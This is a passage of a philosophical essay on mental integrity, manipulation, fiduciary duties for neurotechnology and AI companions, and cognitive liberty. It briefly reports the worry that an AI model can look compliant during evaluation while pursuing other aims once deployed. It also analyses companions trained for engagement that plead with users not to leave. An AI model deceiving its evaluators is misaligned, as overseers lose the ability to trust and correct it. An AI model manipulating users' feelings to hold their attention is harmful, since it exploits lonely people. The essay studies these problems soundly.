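Loss of control over his mood doesn't seem to explain why the housemate's treatment of Lucien was wrong. Mental integrity is often defined in terms of control, and *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes an example from advisers to the UN Human Rights Council. But Douglas supposes that a brain tumour had fixed Lucien's gloom at a level he couldn't change. Lucien then had no control to lose, but treating him in his sleep still seems wrong. It also doesn't seem to be wrong because someone else now causes his mood. Douglas supposes that a malicious barista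 had been causing the gloom all along by drugging Lucien's coffee, and the housemate's intervention still seems wrong even though someone else was already causing his mood.

A better mood might also change what Lucien wants, leading him to look up his old friends or start a new career, and then we could say that the housemate had interfered with his reasoning. To rule this out, Douglas confines the gloom to dreams. The barista's drug makes Lucien dream that he is lying on his back, watching clouds and feeling rather low. He never remembers these dreams. The housemate's current makes them slightly less gloomy but has no effect on his waking life. Douglas thinks she still wrongs him, at least mildly, though she has not affected his reasoning, his plans or his control over anything.

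The wrong might instead lie in what was done to Lucien's body, since attaching electrodes to a sleeping man is a trespass whatever it does to his dreams. To test this, Douglas imagines a current that changes Lucien's neurons to a similar extent but has no effect on his mind. This is possible in principle if, as most philosophers of mind accept, different arrangements of neurons can produce the same mental state. This second current seems less intrusive than the one that altered his dreams. The trespass on his body is much the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the effects on his mind. Douglas concludes that a right against mental interference best explains this difference.

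The argument is only as strong as its list of alternative explanations, and Douglas considers a few more. The wrong can't be that the housemate controlled Lucien's mind, because it would be no less wrong to use an unreliable device that she could not control. Nor can it be that he could not easily avoid the influence, because it would still be wrong if he had known of her plan and never got round to locking his door. Critics such as the bioethicists Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel think that older concepts can explain such cases. A sceptic might also suspect that what we object to is the housemate's presumption in deciding how Lucien should feel. But if she had tried to improve his dreams and failed, she would have been just as presumptuous and yet intruded on him less, which favours Douglas.

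A more serious limit is that Douglas removes nearly everything that usually matters about a mind, and the wrong that remains may be mild. The argument therefore supports the existence of the right but is little help in judging how much it should count against, say, the benefits of a treatment or a company's freedom to design its products.

### Owning one's mind

The book adds an argument from self-ownership, which holds that people own themselves, so they own their minds and have a right against mental interference. This argument gives the right a foundation that the cases cannot provide, since in 2024 Douglas left open why anyone has it. It also explains why consent matters so much, because an owner can let others in.

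Douglas also answers Rainey's point that rights over the body already protect the brain. He compares the mind to a book. Burning a copy of a novel wrongs whoever owns the copy, and plagiarising the novel wrongs whoever owns the text, so two rights can attach to one object and forbid different things. Rights over the brain and the mind could differ in the same way.

The argument from self-ownership will not persuade people who reject self-ownership. Even those who accept it need a further rule to decide what counts as interference. A landowner can complain if her neighbour walks across her field, but usually not if he paints his house an ugly colour, and ownership alone does not distinguish the two cases. Douglas's rule for minds is the test of sensitivity to reasons.

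### Influence without electrodes

In 2024 Douglas began with a deliberately narrow condition, that an influence is interference if it alters someone's mental states by purely physical means. He then described a case that does not meet it. Instead of using electrodes, the housemate plays Lucien a sound while he sleeps. The sound resembles the buzzing of a lamp that was on when he recently received good news. She correctly expects him to associate it unconsciously with the buzzing and feel some of the same euphoria in his dream. This influence is not purely physical, because Lucien hears the sound and it affects him through a mental process, but playing it seems wrong in much the same way as applying the current did.

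Neither the current nor the sound gives Lucien a reason to feel better, so a definition in terms of reasons can cover both, and the book's version of the right includes some purely psychological influence. In *New Book*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog post announcing *Protecting Minds*, Douglas gives the examples of subliminal images and conditioning, such as designers' use of loot boxes (packages of random rewards in video games) to boost players' desire to keep playing. He thinks both practices "likely" fall within the right.

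A player conditioned by unpredictable rewards may want another round whether or not she has a good reason to play. She can see the loot box open and may know exactly what it is for, so mental interference does not have to be secret, unlike manipulation on some accounts. It also does not have to leave the victim thinking badly. Douglas imagines a neuroscientist who secretly tinkers with someone's beliefs. If the new beliefs were true and reasonable, the neuroscientist might not count as a manipulator on the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, but he would still have interfered with the person's mind.

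Whether the right protects against loot boxes as well as more dramatic interventions like electrodes depends largely on what makes an alteration significant. Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds" (2026), a short piece for a books blog, suggests that significance may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because many others depend on it, like a belief that science is a reliable guide to the truth, or because the person regards it as important, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Douglas is unsure whether later effects count. If someone drugs your coffee to cheer you up, and partly as a result you develop a passion for model trains, it is unclear whether the passion adds to the wrong.

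Conditioning raises a related problem because its effects accumulate. One loot box barely changes a player, but hundreds may change how she spends her evenings, so anyone who assessed each box separately would find nothing significant.

### A stricter view and a narrower one

William Ratoff's *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) defends a stricter theory than Douglas's. Ratoff supports the right with a similar pair of cases. Using a magnetic device to give a sleeping person a harmless desire to be vaccinated seems worse than using it to make their bowels move. Douglas objects to some influences that ignore reasons, whereas Ratoff objects to all of them, at least among adults who have not consented. In his view, anyone who wants to change your mind must present you with a reason. You must respond to it because you are aware of it, and your response must reflect its actual force.

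Awkwardly, Ratoff's analysis seems to condemn some familiar advertising and pension schemes. A 1978 television advertisement for Tab cola gave viewers a reason to buy the drink by mentioning that it had only one calorie, but it also showed beautiful people drinking it, which doesn't seem to be a reason. Employers who enrol staff in a pension by default rely on people's tendency to leave defaults alone. Ratoff replies that most people do find such advertising manipulative, and that the good a pension scheme does may outweigh the wrong. These replies are consistent, but he also thinks that advertisements that only give reasons are rare or nonexistent, so he would have to find some fault with almost every advertisement.

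Ratoff also suggests that these influences may give people reasons after all. Viewers may implicitly believe that attractive people are more trustworthy, and the philosopher Neil Levy argues that a default is a kind of recommendation. But subliminal images can then give reasons too. Familiarity is some evidence that a product is widely used and satisfactory, so an image that makes a brand feel familiar gives the customer a reason to prefer it. To exclude such images, Ratoff requires the reason to be overt, meaning that it does not bypass the person's awareness. The objection to subliminal images is now that they are hidden, so sensitivity to reasons is no longer enough to make an influence permissible.

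Zohny and colleagues agree that some neurotechnologies are worrying because they bypass reasoning, but they reserve the term mental integrity for cases that also reliably alienate people from their own mental states. A thought or mood feels foreign to the person who has it, perhaps distressingly so. Some Parkinson's patients have reported this with deep brain stimulation, although researchers disagree about how much the stimulation is responsible. Such a patient may have consented to the implant and be glad of it, because it lets her do more of what she cares about. Zohny and colleagues can say that she has gained autonomy and lost some mental integrity. Her loss is difficult to explain with a theory of rights, since nobody has wronged her.

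Alienation works less well as a test of whether somebody has been wronged. Lucien wakes up cheerful and feels entirely himself, and a player may regard her desire for another loot box as her own. An influence that caused no alienation would not count as a wrong under this test, even if it had nothing to do with reasons. Zohny and colleagues can fairly reply that those cases concern autonomy in general, but then alienation is one harm among several, and people would need some other protection against the rest.

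### Music, charm and love

Many things that people value also change them without argument. Douglas's research team anticipated this problem in a project plan on CORDIS, the EU's research database. They wrote that the most important objection to the right is that it seems to condemn mundane and widely accepted influences, including some standard marketing.

Emotional appeals are the easiest to defend. Fear responds to danger and pity to suffering, so an appeal to either can draw someone's attention to a real reason. A woman who tearfully begs her brother not to drive home drunk does not bypass his reasoning, even if she never states an argument. If he had drunk only water, her appeal would lose its force. Douglas notes a disagreement over whether a reason has to be explicit or whether a pointed question or a frown can convey one. The more permissive view seems right, since otherwise much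 of family life would count as interference. It also explains why a friend may tell a man that his leaving hurts, if it does. Whether an AI companion may say the same remains in doubt. Lies are harder to classify, because a person who believes a liar is still reasoning. In 2024 Douglas placed deception in a grey area, along with threats, rhetorical techniques and framing.

Music is a harder case because a slow piece in a minor key can make a listener sad although nothing sad has happened. Ratoff responds by calling the music a reason for sadness, just as he calls the smell of baked bread a reason for hunger and Caspar David Friedrich's *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog* a reason for awe. That is plausible for the painting, since awe is a fitting response to what it shows. But if a stimulus is a reason for whatever people normally feel in response to it, beautiful people would count as a reason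 to want cola, and the test would exclude very little.

A better reply relies on the conditions that Douglas attaches to the right. Someone who buys a concert ticket has consented to whatever the music makes him feel, and a busker usually affects passers-by too little to matter. Neither point would help a shop that chose its music to make customers spend more. If the effect were large, the right might well forbid it, but that is hardly a reason to reject the right.

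Charm is the hardest case. Douglas himself raises the example of wearing perfume on a date, which can attract the other person without engaging their reasoning, and which hardly anyone thinks is wrong. The effect isn't always trivial, since a date can change two lives. Consent helps explain why this seems acceptable, because people who go on dates expect each other to try to be attractive. Ratoff similarly says that readers of *Vogue* may implicitly waive their right, because they know they will see beautiful people wearing expensive watches.

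But players also know that a game contains loot boxes, and if they waive their right by continuing to play, Douglas loses one of his main examples. Anyone who appeals to implicit waiver has to explain why going on a date amounts to consent and playing a game does not. One possible difference is that conditioning strengthens the desire to keep playing, which makes consent harder to withdraw.

Consent also fails to excuse a charming salesman, because his customers came only to look at cars. He may do them a small wrong that other considerations easily outweigh. If he does them no wrong, defenders of the right need a principle that exempts some influences even though they ignore reasons. Douglas's definition leaves room for one, since it covers only "some" such influences, but in 2024 he left finding it to future work. His team planned to count an influence as interference only if it is "unilateral".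 That requirement might exempt charm, which usually needs some cooperation from the person charmed, but it might also exempt loot boxes, which need a player who keeps opening them.

The right is mostly compatible with how people fall in love. It concerns what one person does to another, and usually nobody makes two people fall in love. When somebody sets out to win another's love, they usually rely on kindness, jokes and attention, which show what they are like. Love that grows this way is partly sensitive to reasons, because discovering that the kindness was an act can end it. However, people do not love in proportion to merit, which is a problem for Ratoff's demand that a response reflect the actual force of a reason. Douglas's test is easier to pass, since it rules out only processes that are insensitive to reasons. Cassinadri's chemist, whose perfume makes everybody love him, fails even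 that test, because the perfume would work just as well for a cruel man.

### When a device is part of the mind

A right against interference with the mind also depends on where the mind ends. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) discuss the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has dementia and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas Inga remembers it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, if we would count something as part of a mental process if it were inside the head, we should also count it when it is outside.

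Suppose somebody tears out the page with the address just after Otto mentions the museum. On the usual view, this damages Otto's property. On the extended view, it is like removing the memory of the address from Inga's brain, so it may infringe Otto's right to mental integrity. The act also fits Douglas's test, since it gives Otto no reason to change his beliefs. The obvious modern equivalent of Otto's notebook is a phone. Some philosophers set a stricter condition, that the person and the object continuously influence each other, which excludes a camera used for one picture but may include a phone.

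Tesink and colleagues do not endorse the thesis, but they describe what would follow if it were true. Neurotechnology would no longer be a uniquely serious threat to mental integrity, because tampering with a phone could infringe the same right as tampering with a brain. Imprisonment might also infringe that right, by separating offenders from their phones and other objects that form part of their minds.

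The right might also protect neural devices. Tesink and colleagues discuss a real patient with severe depression, whose closed-loop implant responds to brain activity associated with her symptoms. At first, the implant acts on her mind from outside. If it later becomes part of her mind, anyone who reprogrammed it without her consent might be interfering with her mind, even without touching her brain.

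Another patient, R, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. Over several years she came to feel she had new abilities, which seemed inseparable from the implant. When the manufacturer ran into financial difficulties, it forced her to have the implant removed, and she suffered emotional harm for years. On the usual view, any violation of her mental integrity lay in that suffering. On the extended view, the company removed part of her mind, which would plausibly have infringed her right even if she had felt no distress. Her suffering is reason enough to object without the extended view, which matters more when a change to a device causes no noticeable harm. Even then, a right against interference might prevent a company from removing an implant but not require it to keep the implant working.

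The extended mind thesis could also make Douglas's right implausibly broad, so that rearranging the books someone often consults would be a mental trespass. In 2024 he was willing to accept that people wrong each other by interfering with diaries and phones. For readers who find this too much, he suggested limiting the right to the parts of the mind that are not extended, since morality need not protect everything that counts as mind. This fallback is reasonable, but it would make a physical boundary matter again when the test of reasons otherwise makes it irrelevant. It would also leave the status of implants unclear, because they are inside the body but not part of the brain.

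## The case for ordinary wrongs and duties of loyalty

Douglas has trouble saying where his right stops, and charm, loot boxes and phones are all hard cases for it. Some bioethicists think nobody needs to solve these cases, because people already have words for what goes wrong when a device or chatbot reads or influences someone's mind: spying, deceit, taking advantage. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, make four objections to a right to mental integrity and conclude that bioethicists should either use the older concepts or define the right much more narrowly.

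### Too broad, too trusting, blurred and superfluous

Critics object that some experts define the right so broadly that people violate it all the time. If any unrequested change to a person's mental state counts, a colleague who tells a sad story at lunch has infringed the same right as a hacker who takes over a brain implant, and the word "violation" no longer conveys how bad the hacking is. Supporters of the right can narrow it. Ienca and Andorno require direct manipulation of neural signals, and *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny et al., 2023) requires alienation. Both definitions avoid the objection, but they exclude AI companions, which use no neurotechnology.

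A right that people can waive also makes consent decisive. If the wrong lies in altering or reading someone's mind without permission, then permission seems to remove the wrong. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel think such confidence in consent is misguided. A student who accepts the terms of an attention headband does not know what software will be able to infer from the same recordings in two years. Brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine through brain activity, raise another problem. *Consent in flux* describes how users can come to experience the device as part of themselves, which undermines the consent they gave beforehand. Exploitation, by contrast, is wrong even when the victim agrees to it. If a desperate man agrees to sell his house for a tenth of its value, the buyer has still exploited him.

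Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel also object that the right often lumps together altering a brain and recording from it. Stimulating a patient's mood centres changes her mental state, whereas recording her brain activity may expose her secrets without changing her thoughts. If she objects to the recording, her complaint is about privacy or surveillance, and it is unclear what she would gain by calling it a loss of integrity. This objection does not apply to Douglas's version of the right, which covers only alteration.

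The deepest objection to the right is that it is superfluous. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel argue that most violations of mental integrity can be explained as wrongs by existing concepts such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights, surveillance, harm and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. These concepts cover fairly ordinary cases well, and the people wronged don't have to show that anybody touched their brain. The student can complain of surveillance, and of exploitation if the software offers her an upgrade when she is least attentive. The man whose companion says that it hurts when he leaves can complain that the company manipulates him and profits from his loneliness.

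Douglas designed the story of Lucien's dreams so that such concepts would not apply. The housemate's current does no harm, takes no data and exploits nobody. If she still wrongs Lucien more than she would by using a current with no mental effects, the list of ordinary wrongs is incomplete. But Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel claim only to explain most cases, and a wrong that occurs without any of the others will seldom decide a dispute over a commercial product.

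Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* replies by comparing the right to mental integrity with rights to bodily, territorial and data integrity. Each of these protects a boundary that matters because it keeps an underlying system integrated. Mental integrity would have its own boundary, different from those that define people's rights over their bodies, selves or lives, so those rights could not replace it. Crossing this boundary without consent would not always be a trespass. Foreign radio broadcasts enter a country without permission, but they do not threaten its territorial integrity as an invasion does. Similarly, a sad story told at lunch can enter a colleague's mind without disturbing how that mind works as a whole.

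This answers the charge of breadth well, but it is less help in deciding which influences threaten a mind's integration. Aas sets out what it would take to specify the right fully, while admitting that it faces many difficulties. A companion that gradually drew a user away from her friends and earlier plans might threaten that integration, but it is unclear whether a nightly plea to stay would. Ordinary wrongs are easier to apply for now, if people can say what they are.

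### What manipulation is

The case depends heavily on the concept of manipulation, because an AI companion may do no measurable harm, leak nothing and tell few outright lies. If nobody can define manipulation, the critics have replaced one vague concept with another.

One proposal is that manipulators bypass their victims' reason. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a dean who wants Beth, an academic, to work harder. The dean hires psychologists who brainwash her into having the values of a tireless scholar, and her own reasoning plays no part in the change. Influence in ordinary life rarely works this way. Victims of guilt trips and flattery still reason, so a strict version of the proposal leaves them out. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include a candidate dressing up for an interview, since her clothes that day are little evidence of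 what she is usually like. Defenders can reply that responding to feelings is often rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would then still have to say which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which is close to the question they started with.

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal, as when a belief is false or an emotion doesn't suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator takes to be the ideal. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he gets Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful and to feel unjustified jealousy, knowing that both are mistaken. On Noggle's account, a guilt trip is also manipulation, because it is an attempt to make someone feel guiltier than they should.

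Emotional blackmail is harder for Noggle to explain. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. She need not be mistaken about anything, and eating is sensible given the threat. Noggle has since extended his account by suggesting that pressure makes people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That may be true of someone who gives in to nagging, but the wife may well judge that it is better to eat.

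Other philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he should take it, but he does so to stay on good terms with her. She has neither persuaded nor forced him. A companion's plea works in much the same way if the man stays to avoid upsetting it. However, few philosophers think that all manipulation is pressure, and Iago manipulates Othello with hardly any.

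Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. The manipulator finds a weak point in how someone makes decisions and exploits it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives an example that fits this definition. Ms Jackson, who is ninety, demands an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it. Instead he tells her that 10% do not, and she turns it down. Both figures are true, but she does not know that his choice between them determined her decision.

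Manipulation does not have to be hidden. A teenager who nags for a phone is manipulative but hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people often resent an advertisement because they can see that it is manipulative. That complaint would make no sense if manipulation had to be hidden.

Klenk distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator uses whatever brings about the result he wants, without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to act. A persuader wants the person to see those reasons and would switch methods if this one did not reveal them. Klenk calls the manipulator's indifference negligence and compares it with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. His example is a school cafeteria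 manager who puts healthy food where students will take more of it. The manager means well, but he chose the position for its effect, and it does not show students why they should eat the food. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons too, so a persuader does not have to argue.

This account covers both tricks and pressure, but it also counts many people as manipulators, including parents of young children and some lovers. Klenk accepts that and denies that manipulation is always wrong. He thinks it is wrong where the context calls for persuasion. Patricia Greenspan similarly suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship. A critic who condemns a companion on these grounds has to know what kind of relationship the company has with its users and what terms come with it.

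Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right. If she is correct, critics who appeal to manipulation instead of a right to mental integrity must still identify the right that was infringed, and Douglas could propose the right against mental interference that he defends.

### Manipulation with good reasons

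According to Gorin, someone who gives only good reasons can still be manipulating. Suppose you plan to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. So that he will believe it, you spend the two months giving him sensible advice, sound arguments and truths he can easily check. You then have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks you were manipulating him all along, although you engaged his reason at every point and he had good grounds for trusting you.

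In another of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, but most of her supporters would oppose her policies on it. She adopts popular positions on everything else, argues for them persuasively and wins, then starts cutting emissions. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. She therefore manipulated people into voting for her, even though they did so for good reasons.

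Gorin develops the point from Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge reasons by whether they work. Mills concludes that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that if manipulators do not care about the quality of a reason, they will use good ones whenever those are more effective.

The candidate is the weaker example, because politicians often adopt popular policies and voters partly expect it. Both examples also involve a concealed plan, so perhaps the manipulation lies in the concealment. That reply would help philosophers who think manipulators hide their intentions, but not those who look only for damage to the victim's reasoning, because neither example involves any. Klenk can explain both cases without appealing to concealment, because the liar and the candidate choose good reasons because of the effect those reasons will have.

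A company could use an AI companion the way a liar uses a friendship. The companion might give a user only sound advice for a year while the company waited for the right moment to recommend a product. Anyone who read that year's conversations would find nothing wrong with them. To discover the company's plan, they would have to find out why the system gave the advice.

### When nobody intends it

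The liar and the candidate each have a plan, but an AI system may not. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that philosophers place on manipulators. Many say a manipulator must be able to form intentions. Some also say the intention must have a particular content, such as the aim, in Noggle's account, of making someone fall short of an ideal. Accounts of pressure often include an intention too, since they describe someone who applies the pressure deliberately.

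The requirement of intent is easier to drop from an account that describes only what happens to the victim, because an influence can bypass someone's reason or escape her notice whether or not anybody meant it to. But a grey sky may lower a voter's mood without her noticing, and the weather does not manipulate her, so these accounts need another way to exclude accidents.

People seem able to manipulate others without quite meaning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how she gets them to do it. Joan could still come to recognise her motive, but it is doubtful that an AI companion's model has any such motive to discover.

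Suppose engineers train an AI companion solely to hold people's attention, and it learns to plead with users not to leave at bedtime. Nobody at the company asked for this or imagined that users would feel guilty. On Noggle's original account, this is not manipulation, because nobody intended to lead users into a mistake. A company could then avoid the charge of manipulation by deliberately not finding out how its system keeps people talking, which is hard to accept.

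The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses to the question of whether an AI system without intentions can manipulate people. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that such a system manipulates. They could also say that the system manipulates in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

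The designers seem the right people to examine, and Klenk's test gives a clear answer about them. If they measured only whether users stayed, they would have kept the plea even if it gave users no reason to stay. An investigator could establish this from the training records without guessing at anyone's motives. Engineers may not know at first what the pleas do, but once they have seen the effects, they are choosing to leave the pleas in. Meta's process fits this example less closely because it also relied on human annotators, but they too were judging engagement.

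The test is still too broad. A system trained only to hold attention will also learn to tell good jokes, and its designers would be just as indifferent to reasons in keeping the jokes as in keeping the pleas. To explain why the pleas are worse, a critic has to say what the company owes its users.

### Fiduciary duties

Doctors, lawyers and trustees already owe fiduciary duties, which legally require them to act loyally in the interest of people who have entrusted them with power. A client only has to show that her lawyer put another interest before hers, not that he manipulated her. A lawyer who takes a secret payment from the other side is disloyal even if all his advice is sound, so the duty also covers people who give good reasons from bad motives. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that online platforms should owe similar duties as "information fiduciaries".

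Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to build these duties into brain foundation models. These models learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. One example, BrainLM, learned by predicting missing pieces of brain-scan recordings. Combined with a brain-computer interface, such a model could interpret a person's brain activity and act on it within milliseconds.

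Users of a brain-computer interface cannot check for mistakes the way people who type can by looking at the screen. The model interprets their signals probabilistically, acts too fast for them to intervene, and may draw on activity they are unaware of. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this gives the provider at least as much power as a doctor or lawyer has. They acknowledge that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, so their argument is partly about devices that do not exist yet.

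They adapt three traditional duties. The duty of loyalty forbids the provider from putting profit or a third party before the user, and requires it to disclose facts that might affect its service to her. The duty of care requires thorough testing and monitoring, and support for the user's informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality requires the provider to expose as little revealing brain data as possible and to share it only with informed consent.

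In this design, a base model decodes the signals and proposes an action, such as moving a cursor or sending data to another company. A separate guardian model checks each proposal against a written list of principles and blocks or redirects any that breach them. Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would help train the guardian by scoring its decisions in simulated cases. It would also learn from watching how human professionals handle sensitive information. Testers would then try to trick it. Engineers might also prove mathematically that the system cannot break the most important rules, such as a ban on sharing raw brain data. The hardware would also need protection, because a compromised chip could leak data or bias the output.

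Their main example is a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm. The model detects both her conscious intention to reach for something and the preparatory brain activity that comes before she is aware of any intention. If its makers cared only about performance, it might start the arm on the early signal, before she had made up her mind. The guardian would let the system use that signal to make the arm more responsive, but not to move it. It would also compare the system's predictions with what she then did and, if they diverged, recalibrate the system to prioritise her conscious signals.

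Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report a working guardian, and they warn that an AI model can learn to look compliant during evaluation while pursuing something else once deployed. They therefore want outside review boards, legal liability, changes to how companies are run and international standards as well. They also draft a model clause for privacy law, under which any business that collects or processes neural data would owe its customers all three duties.

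### From implants to companions

Most companions would fall outside that clause because they collect no neural data, which seems arbitrary. Users tell a companion things they might otherwise tell only a doctor, the company can exploit what they say, and they cannot see why the system chose its replies. The same conditions justify fiduciary duties for professionals, and Balkin's proposal does not depend on brain data. Jongepier and Klenk note that personal knowledge makes manipulation more effective. Their example is gaslighting, in which someone who knows the victim's weaknesses gets her to stop taking her own judgement seriously. They also warn that firms exaggerate what they can do with personal profiles, though a user's confessions are probably a better guide to her weaknesses than her browsing history.

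Confidentiality carries over easily, since a guardian could stop a companion from passing confessions to advertisers much as it would block a transfer of brain data. Loyalty is harder to build in. If the robotic arm goes to the wrong place, the user notices, and the guardian can compare the system's guess with what she does next. This check fails when the companion tells the man that it hurts when he leaves, and he stays. His behaviour would suggest that the companion had understood him perfectly, even though its plea influenced him. An implant that changed a patient's mood would raise the same problem, because it would partly cause her later wishes. A guardian for companions would need rules about particular behaviour, such as not pleading with a user who has said goodnight.

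A duty of loyalty might also prevent an AI companion from being the friend that some people want. Friends normally ask things of each other for their own sake, such as comfort when they feel hurt. A fiduciary may not pursue its own interests at the client's expense, and it must disclose conflicts of interest. A companion under that duty might have to tell a user that its provider benefits when he stays, which would make the conversation less intimate. But people can still feel warmly towards someone who doesn't ask them for comfort, as patients do towards doctors.

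### Loyal to what, and who checks?

Suppose the man tells his companion to beg him to stay, because he likes to feel needed. A companion loyal to his present wishes will beg, while one loyal to his long-term interests may refuse and tell him to get some sleep. Companies would probably prefer the first interpretation of loyalty, since they could then describe keeping him engaged as serving him. The second would give a company authority over how an adult spends his evenings.

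Bhattacharjee and colleagues take both seriously. They want a fiduciary system to watch for harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence. But they worry that it might refuse to share a user's brain data with a recipient it distrusts, even though she has weighed the risks and decided to go ahead. As a compromise, they propose that the system warn her and suggest less invasive options. If it detects confusion or pressure, it should pause and explain, then proceed once she shows that she understands. They also favour letting users overrule or modify its decisions.

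This is sensible for a single decision about data. But a companion's effects may build up over hundreds of evenings, and the man may not be confused on any of them. Any warning would also come from the system he is attached to. If he goes to bed because he doesn't want to disappoint his companion, it has served his interests through the same attachment that it might have used against them.

The rule against conflicts of interest avoids part of this problem. A court can forbid a company to sacrifice a user's interests to its revenue without deciding how the user ought to live. If the company introduced pleas because they raised its engagement figures, it has a case to answer, but a user who asks for pleading may have it. Loyalty is easier to enforce as a prohibition than as a duty to do what is best for someone. But nearly every company that sells companionship profits from attachment, so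 a strict rule would threaten the whole business, while a lax one would permit any conflict the company disclosed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest company charters that let directors weigh users' interests against shareholders' returns, or a separate trust to hold the data. Neither removes the need to earn money, and neither would necessarily have saved the seizure-warning implant that patient R lost when its manufacturer ran into financial difficulties.

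Somebody also has to check that the system is loyal. The guardian cannot do this alone, because the company sets its rules and, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept, might change them under financial pressure. Clients can sue a bad lawyer, but a user attached to a companion may be the last person to suspect it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose independent boards, with continuous monitoring that regulators can inspect. Monitoring might reveal, for example, that a neural interface had begun to favour interpretations that increased engagement over those that matched the user's intentions. With companions, this oversight conflicts with confidentiality, because an inspector who read the conversations would see what users had trusted the system to keep private.

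Inspectors could learn a good deal without reading users' conversations by asking what the company measured when it chose one version over another. Meta's figures for breadth and depth would show that it chose versions based on how much people used them. Knowing the measure is not always enough, though. The developers of Ash maintain that next-day return is a fair proxy for benefit, and an inspector would need evidence of how users fared to judge that claim.

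## Adult choice and the limits of consent

A rule strict enough to stop companies from profiting from attachment would also take AI companions away from adults who want them. Defenders of adult choice think such a rule would restrict the mental autonomy it is meant to protect, because cognitive liberty, as Boire, Sententia and Farahany understand it, includes altering one's own mind by chosen means. The same objection applies to a law that keeps willing adults from getting implants.

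### A right to control one's own thoughts

*Thinking What We Want*, by Dore-Horgan and Douglas, gives the most developed philosophical argument for this freedom. Douglas also defends the right against mental interference, which goes naturally with a right to alter one's own mind. The argument begins with people whose own thoughts bother them, such as a man who has quit smoking but thinks about cigarettes whenever he smells smoke, and a woman who keeps remembering a mugging. If therapy, a drug or a brain device could give them control over these thoughts, it seems wrong to stop them from getting it.

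Dore-Horgan and Douglas explain this by comparing the mind with the body. People may use contraception or have a vasectomy because they have a powerful interest in controlling their fertility and because it is their own business. Thoughts meet both conditions, since a person's wellbeing depends heavily on them and nobody else shares them. The smoker should be free to do something about his thoughts even if they don't distress him and he would merely prefer to have fewer of them, so his right is not just a right to improve his health, as a sceptic might claim.

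Dore-Horgan and Douglas think the right does not cover control that someone would use to breach a moral duty, such as the duty to form beliefs in ways likely to lead to the truth. Their view would allow other people to stop a man who assaulted a woman yesterday from getting an implant that blocks the memory whenever it is about to surface. It would also allow them to stop a man from training his brain to resist evidence of global warming. This exception is surprisingly large. Most defenders of adult choice would want to leave alone a man who keeps an AI companion because it agrees with all his opinions, yet he is not so different from the man who resists evidence.

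The right also covers only gaining control over one's mind. Dore-Horgan and Douglas decline to extend it to illegal drugs in general, partly because addiction plausibly reduces that control. The same reasoning applies to AI companions. Someone who talks to one to calm down before an exam is gaining control over their mood, but someone who keeps meaning to log off and doesn't is losing control. Adults may have a more general freedom to spend their time as they choose, but that is a separate, weaker argument.

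### What patients and lonely people gain

Neurotechnology benefits some patients enormously. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports that in 2024 a young man in Portugal who could not move any part of his body answered questions from a UN conference in Geneva. A brain-computer interface turned his thoughts into words and spoke them in his own voice. Geneva Academy's *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026) reports that deep brain stimulation has relieved depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder in people whom other treatments had not helped.

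According to Cooley's *UNESCO Adopts Global Standards on ‘Wild West’ Field of Neurotechnology* (2025), Kristen Mathews, a partner at the law firm, thinks that fear often drives recent neurotechnology legislation and that much of the hype about the technology is premature. If she is right, legislators are guarding against devices that don't exist, and their laws could delay patients' access to devices that do. UNESCO's November 2025 Recommendation cannot cause such a delay by itself because, as Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) points out, it imposes no enforceable prohibitions. National laws could, particularly if they applied the same rules to a paralysed man's implant and a shopper's headband. The risk of delay is a good reason to draft laws narrowly, but not to exempt consumer devices.

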